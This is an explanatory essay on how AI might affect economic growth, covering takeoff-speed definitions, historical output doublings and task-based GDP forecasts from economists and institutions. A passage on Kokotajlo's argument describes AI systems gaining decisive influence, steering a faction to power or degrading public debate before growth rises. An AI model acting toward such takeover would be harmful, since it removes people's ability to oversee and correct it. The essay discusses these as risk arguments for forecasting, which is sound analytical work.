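Christiano expects a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a worse version of something than the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would still have a large effect on the economy. He argues that AI should be able to raise growth to something like 50 percent a year before it can raise growth to 100 percent, and he expects the gap between the two to be years rather than months or decades. Most technologies have followed this pattern, and he considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

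The human brain might be another exception. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours but far less than a third of our technology. If AI one step short of the decisive system were similarly limited, it would add little to the economy, and growth would stay ordinary until the decisive system arrived. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers will try to make each system as useful as they can.

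Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this step. Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system has precursors but denies that a system with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. A small change in design made human intelligence far more general than a chimpanzee's, and he thinks AI developers could come across a similar change. He also doubts that weaker systems could get past regulators quickly enough to double the economy. He points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little when design is no longer what delays vaccines. He expects output to stay near its trend until AI abruptly ends the world.

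Yudkowsky's point about regulation doesn't depend on his views about superintelligence. Even if Christiano is right that weaker AI will be very useful, output will not double in four years unless firms adopt it in that time. Christiano's argument is stronger as a prediction about what AI will be able to do than about GDP.

Christiano also describes a slow takeoff as one in which AI affects the world *sooner*. Yudkowsky objects that this is true only relative to the date of superintelligence, and that people who expect slow takeoffs usually expect AI's large effects to come at a later calendar date. Another essay, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, criticizes the use of "slow" to mean "smooth", since a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time.

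How a longer climb affects a GDP forecast depends on which date stays fixed. If both climbs start on the same date, the longer one leads to less output, as in the earlier examples. But if two worlds both reach 69.3 percent growth in 2040, one after a two-year climb and the other after a ten-year climb, the second produces 14 times as much as the first that year.

### When AI output triples every year

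The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could develop gradually without passing Christiano's test. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. While the AI part is small, it can grow extremely fast without much effect on total output. For example, if AI accounts for 1 percent of output and triples in a year, it adds only two percentage points to growth. By the time the AI part is large enough to noticeably affect total output, it may be about to take over the economy.

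In his reply to the essay, Christiano considers a simple case where AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output. (He calls this the "perfect complements" model at one point, evidently by mistake.) AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant at 1 unit, total output first doubles within a single year when AI output grows from 1 unit to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 of a unit. Total output therefore grew from 1.01 to 2 over the next four years, a factor of 1.98, which is just short of a doubling and makes the takeoff narrowly fast.

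If human output grows by 3 percent a year, total output rises by a factor of 2.2 over the four years, which makes the takeoff slow rather than fast. The next table keeps human output growing at 3 percent a year and varies the growth of AI output.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI's share of output when the first one-year doubling begins | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
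|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 66% | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3 | 49% | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 4 | 33% | 1.7-fold | Fast |
| 10 | 11% | 1.3-fold | Fast |

A takeoff counts as slow if AI output grows by a factor of less than about 3.2 each year. Even in a slow case where AI output triples each year, total output grows by 6, 10, 23 and 52 percent in successive years and then doubles in the fifth.

At the time of his reply, Christiano thought that the economic output of general AI systems was more than tripling each year, which in this model would lead to a fast takeoff. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent in 2018 to 40–50 percent, with most of that probability on paths close to the boundary. The main reason he did not go higher was that he thought the model left out several things that would slow the takeoff.

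One is complementarity, which means that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. A simple formula with this property is

$$Y = M + H + 2\sqrt{MH}$$

where *M* is what the machines would produce alone and *H* is what people would produce alone. Nine units of human work and one unit of machine work yield 16 units of output instead of 10. AI therefore raises output noticeably while its own contribution is still small. If *M* triples every year and *H* is constant, output quadruples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, where simple addition gave a factor of 1.98. The takeoff stays slow unless machine output grows more than about 5.6-fold a year.

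AI systems may do well on short tasks while people remain better at long ones, so each makes the other more productive. Christiano gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that this complementarity alone would produce an unambiguously slow takeoff. If complementarity were much stronger than in the formula (an elasticity of substitution below one), a fixed amount of human work would cap output, and annual doublings could not continue.

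Christiano also expects shortages of computers and other capital to slow the takeoff, and AI investment to grow more slowly once it is already enormous. But AI firms may use much of their AI for AI research, which would speed up progress while AI was still doing the work of millions of people rather than billions. That research also makes output harder to measure. Christiano thinks some reasonable ways of valuing the research would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one.

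### Historical cases

AI Impacts applied Christiano's test to economies that grew much more slowly than today's. It looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years, *n*, without having doubled earlier within 4*n* years. It found two apparent cases in Wikipedia's table of historical world output, which draws mostly on DeLong's estimates.

The doubling of output between 4000 and 3000 BC is the clearer case of a fast takeoff. It took 1,000 years, and output had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The other case is the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which includes the beginnings of agriculture. It would count as slow only if output had doubled earlier within 24,000 years. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely because sparse records for the end of the period before 10,000 BC show output growing at a rate that would take about 45,000 years to double it.

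A third candidate, the doubling of output in the 300 years after 1300, narrowly fails to qualify. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, before a decline.

The industrial revolution, the precedent people usually cite for AI, was slow both by this standard and by Davidson's ratios. In the dataset he uses, compiled by David Roodman, each doubling between 1100 and 1913 took between a third and a half as long as the one before. The ratios since then have all been below 2. Even the twenty-year climb in the earlier table, with a ratio of 4.1, would be more abrupt than any of these.

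The two fast cases are weak evidence about AI because both come from the least reliable part of the series. The dates there are centuries or millennia apart, so a doubling that took 600 years could look like one that took 1,000. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense may have a precedent in the adoption of farming.

### Decisive events before growth rises

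Daniel Kokotajlo, who led that search for AI Impacts, later argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that output is the wrong thing to measure. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could easily come before world growth rises at all.

He gives several ways this could happen. Speeding up the whole economy requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, but one system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to guide a political faction to power. Building factories and finding customers for new products can take years, while some wars and political takeovers are quicker. Rival governments might also keep their best AI secret, or AI-written propaganda might damage public debate so badly that people can't agree on how to respond.

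His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still growing at close to its old rate. He argues that if AI resembles a much faster industrial revolution, the equivalent of those conquests could happen before GDP growth looks unusual.

Kokotajlo also describes a takeoff that is slow in most ways people care about but fast in output. Weaker AI alarms everyone and makes large profits, but it takes years to spread through the economy, and much better systems arrive before it has done so. World growth then goes from 3 percent to 300 percent, with no period near 30 percent in between. In another scenario, a single AI system gains decisive influence soon after a government builds it, but it costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. That is too expensive for it to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles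 over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, he still expects growth to rise before the point of no return, partly because he thinks AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so firms could deploy each generation in the months or years before a much better one appears.

Christiano also disputed the history. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast for the time, and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, when world population grew by only 0.18 percent a year. Growth in at least one of the conquering countries had therefore risen well before 1700, but the rise did not show in the world average. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his view less than he had thought, but still thought the point of no return would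 probably come first.

Christiano's correction is convincing, but it supports watching the leading country's GDP rather than the world's, and it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's argument about delays. Davidson, who does report GDP measures, also warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. These points don't count against forecasting GDP for its own sake, but they do mean that ordinary growth figures would be poor evidence that AI was still harmless.

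### Using the definition in a GDP forecast

Someone who predicts both a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense and an eventual one-year doubling of output expects output to double over some four-year period first. Growth would average at least 19 percent a year during those four years, so annual statistics would show extraordinary growth before the most extreme growth began. The prediction doesn't specify when either doubling will happen or how long the fast growth will last.

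The label "slow" or "fast" is also a poor guide to the level of output. Among climbs in the growth rate that start on the same date and level off at 69.3 percent, one of 1.5 years is fast and one of 2 years is slow, but once both are complete, the faster climb leads to only 18 percent more output. Climbs of 3 and 20 years are both slow, yet once both are complete, the 3-year climb leads to about 280 times as much output as the 20-year climb.

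Davidson's measure, the number of years growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent, is easier to use. If that rise takes four years and is linear, the growth rate increases by 3.75 points a year and takes about seven years to go from 3 to 30 percent. A forecaster can use that duration directly in the growth formula.

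## Cautious forecasts: adding up cost savings task by task

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect on growth expect it to add about 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for roughly a decade. That is far too little to count as either a slow or a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. Most of these forecasts use the same method, which Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting". The forecaster lists the tasks people do at work, estimates how many of them AI will make cheaper and by how much, and adds up the savings.

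### Hulten's theorem

Suppose payroll work makes up 2 percent of an economy's costs, and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The saving frees 0.2 percent of the economy's resources for other uses, so output can rise by about 0.2 percent. The economist Charles Hulten showed that this multiplication gives the right answer for a whole economy, however its industries buy from and sell to each other, provided that the change is small and markets allocate resources efficiently. In symbols,

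$$d\ln \text{TFP}=\sum_i s_i\,d\ln a_i$$

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is task *i*'s share of total costs and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is productivity in that task.

The theorem lets a forecaster ignore how the economy rearranges itself. Firms will probably use more payroll services once they are cheaper, and some payroll clerks will move to other work. But in an efficient economy the last worker in each job produces about the same value, so moving a few workers between jobs changes total output very little. If AI made half of all work nearly free, most of the change in output would come from the rearrangement, and today's cost shares would predict that change poorly.

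Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to AI. His calculation comes down to four numbers:

$$\text{TFP gain}=\text{exposed share}\times\text{profitable share}\times\text{labour-cost saving}\times\text{labour share}$$

The exposed share is the fraction of GDP that comes from tasks AI could help with. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks where using AI would be worth the money. The calculation also multiplies by labour's share of costs because a tool that saves a clerk's time does not reduce the rent on the clerk's office.

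### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu takes the exposed share, 20 percent, from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how much of each task in an American occupational database a language model could do. The profitable share, 23 percent, comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who compared the cost of automating visual tasks with computer vision to the cost of paying people to do them. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of all tasks.

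He puts the labour-cost saving at 27 percent, the average of a 40 percent gain in professional writing and a 14 percent gain in customer service. Labour accounts for about 57 percent of costs in the affected tasks, so their total costs fall by 15.4 percent. TFP therefore rises by 0.046 × 0.154, or 0.71 percent, over ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, but much of the remaining work depends on context, such as diagnosing an unusual patient. Cunningham reports that allowing for these harder tasks lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator built on the formula, lists a slightly lower labour share for Acemoglu, 53.5 percent, which gives a gain of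 0.66 percent.

These figures are for TFP. GDP should rise by more, because a more productive economy also invests more. If capital's share of income is a third, output per worker eventually rises by about 1.5 times the gain in TFP, so Acemoglu's 0.71 percent gain in TFP would raise GDP by a little over 1 percent.

### The same formula with different inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula and get an answer almost ten times as large.

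| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Range Aghion and Bunel consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Labour-cost saving | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour share | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 0.07–1.24 points |

The gap comes from three changes that multiply to nearly ten. The exposed share is three times as large, the profitable share is a little over twice as large, and the cost saving is one and a half times as large.

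The change to the profitable share is the easiest to defend. Svanberg and colleagues' 23 percent reflects prices at the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs have been falling by 22 percent a year. At that rate, the share would rise to about 50 percent within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 percent. Changing only the share in Acemoglu's calculation, from 23 to 50 percent, raises his result from 0.07 to 0.15 percentage points a year.

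Aghion and Bunel have weaker evidence for their exposed share. It comes from a study that rates the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks, and it is a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP. Their cost saving is higher largely because they include an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant gained 56 percent. Acemoglu left it out because it tested a single narrow programming exercise.

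Treating gains in output per hour as cost savings also overstates the savings. A worker who gets 40 percent more done in an hour reduces the labour cost of each unit by only 29 percent. Some of the experiments measured time saved and others measured output per hour, so averaging their results mixes two quantities that diverge as the gains get larger.

Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points a year their median estimate, but it comes from one chosen set of inputs. Two of the three inputs they vary are at or near the top of their ranges. The midpoints of all three would give about 0.43.

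They compare the result with two earlier technology booms. In Europe, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent during the wave of electrification in 1921–32. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent during the computer and internet boom of 1996–2007. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This comparison attributes the whole acceleration in each period to one technology. It also assumes that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which people who expect explosive growth deny.

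### Forecasts from institutions

Published forecasts differ in what they measure as well as in what they predict. A 0.6-point gain in TFP and a 0.9-point gain in labour productivity can be the same forecast, because higher TFP brings extra investment. Forecasts also differ in which technologies they cover. Haskel and Corrado list McKinsey's 2023 forecast as 3.5 points a year, while Cunningham lists it as 0.1 to 0.6. The higher figure includes other kinds of automation as well as generative AI.

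*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) gave the first estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It forecast that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. A later abstract of the paper, quoted by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary in *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), raises the TFP range to 0.3 to 0.9 points.

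The OECD economists differ from Acemoglu in several ways. They use a 30 percent gain at the task level and count all of it towards TFP, without multiplying by the labour share, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer. They add the benefit that other industries get from cheaper inputs. They then make a deduction because industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a larger share of GDP as other products get cheaper.

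*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a follow-up by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, estimates gains of 0.4–1.3 points of labour productivity for the United States and Britain and 0.2–0.8 for Italy and Japan. The gap is partly due to industrial structure, since finance, professional services, telecoms, media and software make up about a quarter of the American economy but around 15 percent of Italy's or Japan's. The OECD was still using the overall range in 2026, when *G7 France*, a publication for that year's summit, cited it as 0.2 to 1.3 points.

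The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, follows Acemoglu more closely. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025) also takes the profitable share to be 23 percent, but estimates that 40 percent of GDP is exposed, twice Acemoglu's figure. Arnon and Acemoglu use the same ratings but read them differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five bands and, for convenience, gave each band a score. The band for tasks where AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work has a score of 0.5. Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could do more than half the work, so he read this score as 50 percent and excluded the band. Arnon included it at 70 percent, the middle of the range.

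Goldman Sachs has published two figures for the United States that are easy to confuse. *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* gives a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year in productivity growth over ten years, while *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives a boost to GDP growth of only 0.4 points by 2034. The larger figure is a gross effect that assumes widespread adoption. The smaller one is the net amount by which the bank's economists raised their growth forecast. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who wrote both analyses, explain that the existing forecast already assumed a good deal of technological progress, much of it from computing, and that they expect productivity growth from other sources to slow.

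Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) gives the yearly forecasts behind the net figure. AI would add 0.1 points to growth in 2027, bringing it to 2 percent, and 0.4 points in 2034, bringing it to 2.3 percent. Without AI, growth would be 1.9 percent in both years. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) still forecasts 2.3 percent growth in the early 2030s. Adding the gross 1.5 points to a standard baseline would count some of the same technology twice.

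The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, appears to have one of the highest forecasts. Cunningham lists it at 2.5 points a year, based on a model by Aldasoro and colleagues in which GDP is almost 30 percent higher after ten years. Aldasoro and colleagues assume that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, a figure they took from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023). They then work out how much extra investment and trade between industries would follow, so their forecast isn't independent evidence for the 1.5 points.

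| Forecast | Place | Measure | Period | Added by AI per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, *Miracle or Myth?* | United States | TFP | 10 years | 0.25–0.6 points |
| OECD, Filippucci and colleagues | United States, Britain | Labour productivity | 10 years | 0.4–1.3 points |
| OECD, Filippucci and colleagues | Italy, Japan | Labour productivity | 10 years | 0.2–0.8 points |
| Penn Wharton, Arnon | United States | TFP | To 2035 | 0.15 points on average |
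| Goldman Sachs, gross | United States | Labour productivity | 10 years of wide adoption | 1.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs, net | United States | GDP | In 2034 | 0.4 points |
| BIS, Aldasoro and colleagues | Model economy | GDP | 10 years | About 2.6 points |
| IMF, Misch and colleagues | Europe | Productivity | 5 years | 0.2 points |
| IMF | World | GDP | Medium term | 0.1–0.8 points |
| European Central Bank, Bergeaud | Euro area | TFP | 10 years | 0.3 points |
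| US Congressional Budget Office | United States | TFP | 10 years | 0.1 points |

*The BIS, European Central Bank and IMF Europe figures follow Cunningham's compilation.*

The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the official forecasts for American budget debates, is a recent addition. It made room for AI in its February 2026 outlook, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*

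Few of these forecasts cover the whole world. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in other developed markets by 2034, 0.2 in the more advanced emerging markets and less elsewhere. Weighted by each group's share of output, those figures imply that AI would add no more than about 0.3 points to world growth. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), another OECD paper, predicts that poorer countries will benefit less because they have fewer of the office-based services where AI helps most. Many also lack reliable internet access, trained workers and finance for new equipment.

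### Why growth returns to trend

The task formula gives a fixed total gain, so the annual figure depends on how many years the forecaster spreads it over. Acemoglu uses ten. If he had used five, as Misch and colleagues do for Europe, his 0.07 percentage points a year would have become 0.14 with no change in his view of AI.

Arnon replaces the simple division with an adoption curve. He multiplies the eventual gain by the share of profitable uses that firms have adopted. AI's contribution to growth then depends on how much that share rises each year. If the eventual gain is 3 percent and adoption goes from 30 to 40 percent in a year, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to TFP growth that year. A later rise from 90 to 92 percent adds only 0.06 points. When adoption stops rising, AI no longer adds to growth.

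In Arnon's forecast, AI's contribution to TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and a peak of about 0.2 in 2032, then falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s. TFP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would have been without AI, about 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. A small growth effect of just under 0.04 percentage points a year persists, because the industries that gain most from AI also have faster productivity growth in general and become a larger part of the economy.

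Aghion and Bunel also treat their 0.68 points as temporary. Growth fell below its pre-boom rate after both of their historical examples, to 1.4 percent in Europe after electrification and 1.0 percent in the United States after the internet boom.

In work summarised by Cunningham, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek forecast output with and without a lasting effect on growth. They first suppose that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive and that this work accounts for 60 percent of the economy's value, which raises output by 18 percent over ten years. This is the same kind of multiplication as Acemoglu's, but it assumes that everyone adopts AI. In a second scenario, they add one percentage point to annual growth permanently because they expect more productive researchers and engineers to develop new technology faster.

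If productivity grew at 1.5 percent a year without AI, output after 20 years would be 1.35 times its starting level. The 18 percent gain raises that to 1.59, and the extra point of annual growth on top of that raises it to 1.93. After 50 years the three figures are 2.1, 2.5 and 4.1. The extra growth takes about 17 years to contribute as much as the one-off gain, so ten-year forecasts end before then. Cunningham's table lists the second scenario at 2.8 points a year, which is the sum of the two effects. That figure holds only for the first decade, and falls to 1 point a year afterward.

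In the more modest scenario of *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, growth in output per person settles at about 2.1 percent a year in the second half of this century. By 2100, that is 0.3 percentage points above the rate without AI. This increase is smaller than many of those forecast in the table, but because it lasts, it would eventually raise output more than any of them.

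### Large changes in cost

The formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Suppose AI could help with every task, firms used it for all of them, and it reduced the cost of labour to zero. The first three factors would each be 100 percent, so the gain would equal the labour share, 57 percent. Over ten years, that would add about 4.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Low forecasts from this method are therefore not evidence against growth of 30 percent a year.

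The ceiling comes from applying the formula to large changes, although Hulten's theorem holds only for small ones. The next table compares the product of cost share and cost saving with the exact gain in an economy with two kinds of task, one of which AI makes cheaper. The exact gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task.

| Cost share of affected tasks | Fall in their cost | Simple product | Exact gain, elasticity 0.5 | Exact gain, elasticity 1 | Exact gain, elasticity 2 |
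|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.52% | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 30% |
| 30% | 99% | 30% | 88% | 298% | 2,970% |

When costs fall only slightly, multiplying exposure, adoption and cost savings gives nearly the right answer, and the elasticity hardly matters. When costs fall by 99 percent, the productivity gain could be anywhere from less than a doubling to a thirtyfold increase, depending on the elasticity, which can't be inferred from those three inputs.

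Measuring cost declines in logarithms removes the ceiling and improves the approximation. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) do this in scenarios that run to 2030. In the most extreme scenario, AI makes each affected use 55 percent cheaper. The MIT Stone Center finds that the simple product then gives a gain of 14.4 percent over six years, compared with 13.4 percent in the full model. The formula therefore still works tolerably well for changes much larger than Acemoglu's, but it stops being informative when AI does a large part of all work at a small fraction of the old cost.

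The inputs to these forecasts rule out most of the ways AI might have a large effect. Even the OECD's fastest scenario uses ratings based on the language models of 2023, with additional software built around them. Several of the experiments used to estimate the cost savings tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or early versions of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Arnon does allow for improvement by assuming that the labour-cost saving grows from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, and his forecast depends heavily on that assumption. His starting inputs, combined with Acemoglu's labour share, would give an eventual gain of only about 1.3 percent.

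These forecasts include almost no physical work. Arnon rates 76 percent of office and administrative work as exposed to AI, but only 9 percent of construction and 3 percent of cleaning and grounds maintenance. According to Cunningham, Goldman Sachs's original analysis left out outdoor jobs and physical labour. These ratings are sensible for a chatbot but would be badly wrong for an economy with capable, inexpensive robots.

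The method also counts savings only on tasks that people already do. A similar calculation in 1995 might have included savings on sorting letters but not the value of a search engine. Arnon says his forecast omits new products, new tasks, changes in quality and effects on innovation. The effects on innovation could be the most important omission, because AI that speeds up research would raise productivity in every later year. Aghion and Bunel expect such an effect and think it would be permanent, but they don't estimate its size.

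### Central estimates and lower bounds

The strongest argument for task accounting is that other people can check it. Acemoglu's disagreement with Aghion and Bunel is over three numbers, and better data could settle at least two of them. Surveys can measure how many firms use AI, and experiments can measure how much time it saves. Exposure is harder to measure because it depends on someone's judgement of a written task description. Bergeaud had GPT-4 judge almost 17,000 of these descriptions. Arnon and Acemoglu interpreted the same ratings differently, which shows how much can depend on a small decision at this stage. Even so, task accounting is easier to check than a forecast of 30 percent growth, which rests on quantities that nobody has been able to observe, such as how much research a fully automated laboratory would produce.

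History also supports caution over a ten-year horizon. Arnon finds that 40 to 50 percent of workers typically use a major new workplace technology by the end of its first decade, and that adoption then slows. Briggs and Kodnani note that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer came more than ten years after the inventions, and only once about half of the affected businesses had adopted them. Electricity did little for productivity until owners rebuilt their factories. At first they kept the single central shaft that had driven all their machines under water power, and the large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

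Estimates that don't rely on lists of tasks give similar results. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, uses trends in investment in software, data and research. His central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*. But this approach also extrapolates from earlier digital technology, so its agreement with the task-based estimates is weak evidence about the effects of AI that differs greatly from earlier software.

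Writers often describe these forecasts as limits on what AI could do. Acemoglu presents his result as a maximum, with TFP rising by "no more than" 0.71 percent in ten years. *Ignore the doomsayers*, by Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, estimates 0.68 points a year and says this "should be seen as a lower bound" because it leaves out automated research. Taken literally, the two claims contradict each other, since over ten years the paper's minimum would be nearly ten times Acemoglu's maximum.

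Neither figure is a bound. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 leaves out one favourable effect, but it could still be too high because its other inputs could be, and their own range goes down to 0.07. They also leave out an unfavourable effect, the possibility that a few dominant technology firms will keep new competitors out. A real lower bound would be close to zero, because it would have to allow for abandoned AI projects, lower-quality work, and savings that appear in experiments but not in ordinary workplaces. Acemoglu's figure is a maximum only if AI stays about as capable and as expensive as it was when he wrote.

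Both are better read as central estimates for a future in which AI remains a tool for office work and spreads about as fast as computers did. The probability of that future has to come from another source. Goldman Sachs's 2025 forecast, for example, puts growth at 2.3 percent in the early 2030s and lists artificial general intelligence as an upside risk that could cause "a large acceleration in productivity growth", but gives no probability for it.

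## How the pace of adoption sets the pace of growth

Even very capable AI has no economic effect if nobody uses it, as the economist Anton Korinek points out in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). So people who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 can still disagree widely about GDP. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) runs one model of the American economy at three speeds. By the start of 2030, GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI in the "modest" scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the "substantial" one and 32.4 percent higher in the "extreme" one.

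Anthropic published the paper through its Anthropic Institute. It develops the Claude AI models, so it has a commercial interest in how powerful people expect AI to be. The authors do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Peter McCrory, one of the authors, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined".

### The parts of the model

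In the model, a task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance is one occurrence of it, such as a single contract review. Three numbers determine the gain in TFP: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the share of instances of those tasks in which people or firms use it, and the productivity gain from each use. This is the task-based cost formula again, with the cost savings in logarithms.

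In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks by 2030, and firms use it 40 percent of the times those tasks are done. Each use lowers costs by 36 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Labour receives 60 percent of income, so TFP rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent.

AI can either do an instance alone or help a worker do it faster. In the model, both raise TFP equally because the cost saving is the same, but doing the work alone raises GDP more. It leads firms to want more computers and other capital, and the additional capital raises output further. The paper's approximate formulas give a GDP gain of about 9 percent for the substantial scenario, where AI does three-quarters of its work unaided. They would give about 5 percent if AI only assisted workers.

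In the modest scenario, new human tasks partly offset the automation, with one appearing for every two that AI takes over. This is close to the American experience between 1987 and 2017. In the extreme scenario, no new human tasks appear.

The result also depends on how much capital the economy can add by 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital increases its supply by 3 percent. They acknowledge that this is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that investors around the world finance computing equipment and that companies can build it within a year or two. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain would be 21 percent if supply rose by 1 percent instead of 3, and 43 percent if capital were unlimited at an unchanged price.

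### Three paths from the same start

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI affecting 14 percent of tasks and in use for 10 percent of their instances. The first figure comes from data on how people use Claude at work, and the second is a judgement informed by surveys of firms. Both shares then follow logistic curves, the S-shape that economists commonly use for the spread of a technology. The share of instances in which people use AI, *d*, is

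$$d(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(t-t_{1/2})}}$$

where *t*<sub>1/2</sub> is the date when use reaches half and κ sets the speed. On such a curve, the ratio of use to non-use grows by a constant percentage each year. It starts at 1 to 9 and multiplies every year by 1.3 in the modest scenario, 1.7 in the substantial one and 2.1 in the extreme one. The share of tasks that AI affects follows the same kind of curve, but with a ceiling of 62 percent, because the model lets AI affect only cognitive occupations such as management, professional, sales and office work.

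| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
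| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

*Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year and unemployment would stay at 3.8 percent.*

The GDP gain in the extreme scenario is about twenty times the gain in the modest one because three smaller differences multiply together. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks, firms use it in three times as many instances, and each use saves about 2.7 times as much, measured in logarithms.

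Adoption changes the GDP gain by a factor of about three. If the extreme scenario's AI were used in only 20 percent of instances, the paper's equations would give a gain of roughly 10 percent instead of 32. If the modest scenario's AI were used in 60 percent of instances, the gain would be about 5 percent instead of 1.6. Rapid adoption of weak AI and slow adoption of powerful AI would both leave the economy far short of the extreme scenario.

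Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, puts US GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion in the three scenarios, in 2025 prices. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited the $44 trillion figure at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok. He described AI in that scenario as doing almost all knowledge-based tasks, Financial Express reports. But in the paper, AI does a little under half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

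### When the paths separate

Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Their curves show why.

| Share of all work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
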